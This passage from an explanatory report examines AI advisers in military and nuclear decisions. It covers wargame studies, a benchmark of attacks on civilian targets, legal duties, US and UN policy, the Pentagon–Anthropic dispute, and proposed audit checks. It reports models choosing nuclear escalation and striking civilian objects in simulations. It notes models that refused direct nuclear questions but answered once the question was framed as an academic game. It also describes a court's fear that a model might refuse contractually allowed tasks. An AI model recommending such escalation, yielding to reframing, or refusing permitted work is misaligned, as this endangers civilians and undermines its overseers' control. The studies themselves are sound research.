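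All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two cases were accidents. Payne's program sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate the confusion of war, and both times it did this to GPT-5.2. Accidents of this kind occurred in 86% of games, and Jacobs wrongly describes them as the models exceeding what their own reasoning supported.

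### What a deadline changes

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75% of the games. A model that seems cautious in one test can therefore be aggressive in another.

This is weaker evidence about machine speed than it looks, because the deadlines were a fixed number of turns and did not give the models less time to think. The models were responding to a scenario in which defeat would soon be final. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their separate effect is uncertain. Some prompts also encouraged boldness by describing one leader as unpredictable or warning that an opportunity might not come again.

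*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports different results from a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The models avoided war when they set their own aims, and again after the researchers gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the objective may matter more than the model's general disposition. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design explains the result.

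### The same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a task closer to advice: recommending one of a few courses of action to a real country in a hypothetical situation. The researchers varied the country and wording of 151 scenarios to create 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

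In crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model recommended actual use less than 2% of the time. Part of the gap between this result and Payne's comes from small risks adding up over a long game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, a game would have a 47% chance of at least one use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the games having winners and losers and from each side reacting to the other.

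The models often gave inconsistent answers. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% (42% for DeepSeek), a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this inconsistency, but asking several times would expose it. Consistent answers are not necessarily restrained, however, since Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often.

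Details that a user might barely notice also changed the answers. The models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the US, which may partly reflect the countries' real policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. It used a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them won outright. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers called the decision a move in an academic game.

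Prompt wording can also reduce escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models. All of them escalated more after prompts that primed them for coercion, while prompts that stressed norms strongly reduced escalation.

### Comparing models with people

A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same US–China crisis, without nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with people across several geopolitical scenarios. Both groups chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first. Gemini and Claude shifted most, people shifted less, and ChatGPT stayed fairly stable. Whether a model is more aggressive than a person therefore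 depends on the model and the scenario.

Human players are also an imperfect standard for judging the models. League and Dawson point out that games push people towards action in a way that real life does not. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, which makes the models in Payne's games look reckless. But there have been few crises between nuclear powers, and Payne notes that leaders might not have shown the same restraint in a worse one.

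### Attacks on civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models stay within legal and moral limits when they choose targets. The October 2025 benchmark put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 through 90 simulated crises in three regions. It counted attacks on civilian objects, which break the legal duty to distinguish civilian from military targets, and attacks on "dual-use" objects, which have both civilian and military uses. It also scored the civilian casualties expected from each attack the models chose.

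All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a test that stopped after the first few turns would have underestimated the harm.

Drinkall says the benchmark does not predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The tested models are also well behind today's best, and there were no human players, so the results can't show whether a commander would have done better. The comparison between models is more useful, because an army that picks a model is also choosing how much civilian harm the model's advice tends to allow.

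### From a game to a real adviser

A simulation can show that a model's advice is unstable, for example if the model recommends a nuclear strike in one run and talks in the next. A simulation that reveals no failures is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because a real crisis may include an objective, a deadline or a phrase that the test left out. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that militaries should use these simulations to stress-test AI advisers, and that no such simulation should inform planning or policy without separate, auditable evidence that it is safe to rely on.

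Matlin worries that a game's referee can cause escalation. In Rivera's experiment, a language model also wrote the daily summary of events. If a model in that role describes an ambiguous naval manoeuvre as an attack, the players will respond as if they had been attacked, even though nobody ordered an attack.

Games also provide little evidence of what leaders do with advice. A president can ignore a recommendation, phone the other side or ask an ally. Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton quoted by Jacobs, says military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is extremely short. To test that, researchers would have to put real officials in an exercise, give half of them an AI adviser and compare the two groups' decisions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways identify a subtler risk, that a system may recommend escalation because it optimises for tactical success and gives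 too little weight to political consequences. A leader might then be given only military options.

### When faster information buys time

Supporters of AI in command argue that leaders have more to fear from slow and confused information. Drinkall reports that Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defense secretary, said AI could improve both the speed and accuracy of commanders' decisions. The Cuban missile crisis offers some support for this view. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba before all the missiles were ready to fire. President Kennedy had about six days to deliberate in private, and moved from considering an immediate air strike to choosing a naval blockade.

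Good information can also expose a bluff. In the late 1950s Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and many Americans feared the US had fallen behind. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, US intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The US then let Moscow know what it had found. Exposing the bluff reduced American fears, but some historians think it also encouraged Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba to make up for the shortfall.

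Automation can also reduce the pressure to fire first. In 1985 the Soviet Union introduced Perimeter, a system designed to let a small crew in a bunker order retaliation if a nuclear attack had killed the country's leaders. Because retaliation no longer depended on the leaders surviving, they had less reason to launch at the first warning.

The calming effect depends on each side being able to absorb an attack and still retaliate. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can take ten minutes, or a day, to check an alarm, and better sensors help it dismiss false ones. The same technology is dangerous when it helps an enemy find the weapons a country needs to retaliate. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missile launchers. If its enemy can find and destroy half of them, 50 will survive a first strike. If AI raises that number to 95, only five will survive, and the owner has a strong reason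 to fire early rather than wait to check an alarm.

Faster analysis also helps only if leaders use the time it saves to check the warning, and if the new information is independent of the old. Ten AI summaries of the 1983 satellite warning would not have shown Petrov that the satellite had mistaken sunlight for missiles, because all ten would have relied on the same satellite data.

### Promises to keep people in charge

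At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. The following month, the US Congress wrote into law a policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea had promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The US and China were still among the seven, so neither appears to have withdrawn its promise. Governments have been less willing to accept broader commitments. In late 2025 the US and Russia voted against a UN resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems.

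The promises are worth having because they rule out a machine that launches weapons by itself. But people were in control throughout the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and the danger came from wrong information on their screens. RYAN would also have complied with the promises, since its computer only informed Soviet leaders. A president who had three minutes to approve the single option that software recommended would comply too. The 2024 statement set no minimum time for a decision and no rules for warning systems, and it gave neither country a way to inspect the other's software.

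## Setting limits on speed and checking that they hold

The promises about nuclear weapons set no minimum time for a decision, and the law of armed conflict sets none for ordinary strikes. But the law does require attackers to take certain steps before they fire, such as verifying the target, and those steps take time.

### What an attacker must do before a strike

The rule of distinction allows a force to attack only fighters, military objects and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians. The US and Israel never ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules in most detail, but the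 Red Cross considers the rules customary law, which binds every country and armed group.

Suppose software gives a 90% chance that an enemy commander is in a house and predicts that a strike would kill four civilians. The law sets no percentage at which a person becomes a lawful target, so someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. There is also no formula for converting four deaths into military advantage. Planners must also consider whether using a smaller bomb or waiting for the civilians to leave would spare them. Software can help with all of this, but the ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements. It also says that relying on one system's output is unlikely to be enough, because planners have a duty to assess information from all available sources.

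"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A crew under fire can check less than a staff that has weeks to prepare a list of buildings. Human Rights Watch argues that attackers who choose a faster method can't use the resulting lack of time as an excuse. This argument is persuasive for planned strikes on buildings, but less so for strikes on a mobile rocket launcher, which may drive away before anyone can finish a long check.

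Attackers must also be able to roughly foresee what their methods will do, which requires testing. Human Rights Watch thinks armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it. The British Army awarded a contract for a targeting network called ASGARD in January 2025 and used a prototype in a NATO exercise about four months later. An exercise is a good place to try a prototype, but it involves few of the civilians and little of the deception found in a war.

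### Deciding in name only

Militaries usually describe decision-support software as an aid to people, so it has attracted much less regulation than autonomous weapons. But the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, whose work Human Rights Watch cites, argue that the speed and scale of AI-assisted targeting weaken human judgement, and that the software makes errors that people are prone to miss because of their own biases. Together, these problems could lead a force to break the law, especially the duty to take precautions, even when a person formally approves every strike.

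The ICRC describes one way this could happen. If a single system finds the target, assesses the threat and picks the weapon, it replaces several steps at which different people used to exercise judgement, and the last person in the process decides only whether to trust the system.

The usual reply is that commanders remain responsible and existing law is sufficient. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). Lyngaas adds that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but puts no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI.

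A strike on an unverified target can be unlawful without any special rule for AI, and the UN mission that condemned the Minab strike did not need one. But holding someone responsible after a strike requires evidence of what that person knew, and an honest mistake is usually not a war crime. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all relied in good faith on the same wrong file, a court might convict none of them. The law may therefore set adequate duties but lack adequate ways to check whether people fulfilled them.

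### Rules for weapons, but few for advice

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete its attack within the period and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. No equivalent limit protects the review before launch. If Maven recommends a building and an officer approves it after ten seconds, a missile that then flies straight to the building meets the requirement.

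On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

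The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US launched in 2023, is wider in scope, covering decision-support systems as well as weapons. It commits countries to train users to guard against automation bias, but it isn't legally binding and sets no figures for time or workload. Human Rights Watch objects that the abstract language of "responsibility" in such declarations can obscure countries' existing duties under international law.

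The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an expert group agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the treaty's November 2026 review conference, but did not agree on whether the rules should be binding.

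The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the expert group has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether to make it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee where no single country has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

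Even a strong treaty on these lines would probably not cover Lavender, the Gospel or most uses of Maven, because a person approves the target. Governments discussed such software separately, and only informally, in Geneva in June 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring targeting software under rules on testing and human judgement. But someone would have to decide which components count as part of the weapon. These might include a satellite-image detector that feeds Maven and the database that stores its results.

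### The proposals of 2026

Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on AI-based targeting until governments meet several conditions. Targeting systems must not use unreliable data or data collected in violation of human rights. Life-and-death decisions must not become automatic in practice, and the speed and scale of operations must stay within what users can mentally handle. Systems must also be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

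An army could test whether its reviewers can keep up by measuring how many errors they catch. Machine-learning systems are much harder to explain. If Human Rights Watch insisted on a full explanation, the moratorium could amount to a permanent ban on most modern targeting software.

More than 200 civil society groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to AI in kill chains and asked technology companies to stop supplying such systems, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards*. They argue that a "human in the loop" can't prevent the harm and may only rubber-stamp faster killing. A halt would be simpler to define than a set of standards, but it would stop uses that might protect civilians, such as software that searches recent images for a playground.

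Members of the US Congress have mostly proposed standards. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills from May and June. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that an AI system used to apply force makes no more errors than trained people. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain outputs for extra human review, and Adam Schiff's would require tests with a realistic civilian presence. A bill by Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would make the Pentagon study whether AI erodes its staff's skills. According to Just Security, none of the bills settles how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

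Slotkin's test compares error rates, so software would pass if it made slightly fewer mistakes per nomination than people do, even if it produced so many more nominations that total mistakes rose.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added AI rules to its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would write the 2023 directive into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that it would also forbid lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". A critic of Slotkin's bill, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, called the undefined word "appropriate" a loophole, and the objection applies equally to the draft. A House subcommittee's language is broader and covers software for "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces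 Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That describes much of what Maven does.

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier, more because of Iran and the size of the budget than because of AI.

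On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took evidence from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three other experts at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. The commission is a bipartisan House body that can publicise a problem but can't advance a bill.

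The clearest follow-up was a letter from Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, reported in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate the Minab strike and the abandoned boarding of the Chinese ship. This could achieve more than another general standard, because an inspector with access to the records could find out who looked at what.

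### Limits that an opponent would ignore

US military planners worry that any limit on speed would bind their own forces but not an enemy's. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. The new text says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

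Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May that a planned space-based interceptor might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Michael said the 2023 directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries can now do.

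Rivals would also find it hard to verify a limit on speed. Inspectors can count missiles and return a year later to count them again, but a country could show them software that waits for approval and install a different version an hour after they left. Each side would have reason to doubt the other's promise.

These arguments are strong for interceptors, which can't work without advance permission, but much weaker for a list of buildings. If an enemy strikes after checking a target for only two minutes, that doesn't make a building on the US list any more likely to be a barracks. A force's duties to civilians also don't depend on whether the enemy obeys the same duties. Mobile launchers are the difficult case, because a 20-minute check may let one escape and fire.

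In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch answers the arms-race argument by pointing to the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which other countries adopted despite objections from major powers. But the landmine treaty also supports the military's case, because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. A limit is more likely to last if armies have their own reasons to want it, such as not wasting missiles on the wrong buildings.

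### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also try to set limits. Anthropic, whose model Claude the military has used through Maven, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It wanted to keep two restrictions on Claude's use, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes" and said it would not let a private vendor decide how the military operates.

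On 27 February 2026, the day before the Iran campaign began, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant to protect defence systems from sabotage, and the government had historically used it only for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Anthropic sued in two courts.

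Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing of Iran at the time. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models running in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

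The Pentagon won the other case, which concerned a different rule. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The majority said that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

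Both sides have a reasonable point. A military can't depend on a tool that might refuse a lawful order during a battle, and a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The government's broader response was harder to justify, since it could have bought another model.

But the dispute had little to do with most of the targeting failures. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons did not stop the military from using Claude to help pick targets, as long as a person approved them. Anthropic would also have struggled to check whether the military was following its restrictions, because it had no access to the models after delivery. And the military can easily get around one company's limits by using other suppliers. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI, and in June the Pentagon's AI chief declared under oath that a version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven's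 work in the Iran war. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no supplier should be able to block the use of an AI system.

### What an inspector could check

An inspector general, a parliamentary committee or an army's own auditors could check six things without waiting for a treaty.

| Check | Failure it could reveal | Main cost |
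|---|---|---|
| Cap on nominations per reviewer | Staff approve targets faster than anyone could check them | More reviewers, or fewer strikes on busy days |
| Expiry date on intelligence records | Targets rely on evidence that is years old | Analysts' time and new images |
| Log of what each reviewer saw | Reviewers never opened the evidence, or all relied on one source | Secure storage, and staff who feel watched |
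| Planted test errors | Reviewers approve targets that are wrong | Some review time, and a reliable block between tests and weapons |
| Power to slow the system | Nobody is able or willing to hold back the queue | Some real targets escape |
| Published harm figures | Strikes kill more civilians than planners predicted | Investigators, and political embarrassment |

**A cap on target nominations.** Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes and a reviewer spends ten hours of a 12-hour shift on checks. The cap would be 30 nominations per reviewer per day, or 600 for a team of 20. During the Iran campaign, the US struck about 340 targets a day on average. This team could have refused more than four in ten nominations and still approved 340 a day, so the cap would have slowed strikes little on a normal day. Checking the first day's 1,000 targets would have required more reviewers or starting the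 checks earlier.

The 20-minute figure should come from a test. An army could give similar groups of reviewers five, ten or 20 minutes per nomination and see when extra time stops helping them catch errors. An inspector should also look at individual cases, because staff can stay under the cap by counting a compound of ten buildings as one nomination.

Each database entry on a building's use could expire after a year unless it is rechecked. If 1% of buildings change their use each year, annual rechecks would keep the number of wrong entries to about five in 1,000. Without rechecks, it would reach 96 in 1,000 after ten years. Rechecking 50,000 buildings at 20 minutes each would take nearly 16,700 hours a year, or the work of about nine full-time analysts. Rechecking only the buildings that someone nominates would take much less time, but analysts would have to do it during the busiest period.

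The date on an entry must be the date of its evidence, not the date someone last saved it. If staff can renew an entry by opening it and pressing "save", a 2016 photograph will look current. An expiry date would have blocked the Minab entry until someone rechecked it, though a careless check of a new image could still have missed the school.

**Logs.** A useful log records which images and reports a reviewer opened, how old they were, how long each stayed on the screen and what the software recommended. Schiff's bill would require systems to distinguish human actions from machine actions, which is a good start. Storing the log is cheap, since a one-megabyte record for each of 5,000 daily nominations comes to five gigabytes a day. Securing it costs more, because an enemy who stole it would learn what the army knows and how it found out. Time on screen can prove that a check was too short,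 but a long time doesn't prove that the check was good, because reviewers may leave files open to appear thorough.

Planting false target nominations is a way to measure how often reviewers catch errors. If someone outside the headquarters adds ten a day to 600 real ones, the tests take less than 2% of the reviewers' time and produce 400 results in 40 days, enough for a fairly precise estimate. The outsider should copy mistakes from past investigations, such as a clinic still labeled as a military site, and change them often. The worst failure would be a real strike on a test target, so the system must block firing on these targets even if every reviewer approves them.

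**Power to slow the system.** Somebody has to enforce the cap. This could be a duty officer who doesn't report to the commander asking for targets, and who can hold new nominations once the queue exceeds what the reviewers can handle. The power should cover planned strikes but not defence against incoming missiles. An enemy might fill the queue with hundreds of decoys to trigger a hold, so the officer would need to be able to let urgent cases through and record the reason. An inspector can order a drill and time how long the system takes to slow down. If the logs from a campaign record long queues but no holds, the officer probably lacked the power in practice.

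**Published harm figures** are needed because a headquarters can pass the other five checks and still kill many civilians, for example by accepting high expected casualties. The figures should include how many reports of harm the military received, how many it investigated, what standard of proof it used and which strikes involved AI. The Pentagon's inspector general has described the department's civilian-protection efforts as largely "inactive", according to ProPublica's *Amid Mounting War Casualties*, so the US would first have to rebuild the staff who produce the figures.

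A register of near misses would also help, because mistakes caught in time should be much more common than disasters. The Senate committee's draft would create one for AI failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Staff may hide near misses if reports lead to punishment, so an empty register would suggest underreporting.

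The logs and planted errors are probably the best place to start. They cost little and don't slow operations much, and an army could learn from them whether it needs the more expensive limits.

### Police and border agencies

Some civilian rules are more specific. The EU's AI Act treats many police and border systems as high-risk and requires oversight by people who understand the system's limits and are aware of automation bias. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

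The act also requires two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as a face-recognition camera, before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum agencies if it would be disproportionate, and those agencies do much of the work where a second check would matter most.

US civilian agencies, including those that enforce immigration law, follow a 2025 White House budget office memo that requires testing and human oversight for "high-impact" AI. The memo allows waivers and does not apply to national security systems. The Senate's draft defence bill would ban the use of military AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the US, but the ban would apply to the military and would not restrict local police.

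The EU act exempts military and national security systems, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. The exemption depends on how the software is used, so the act covers a face-matching program when police use it to look for a thief, but not when an intelligence service runs its own copy to look for a spy.
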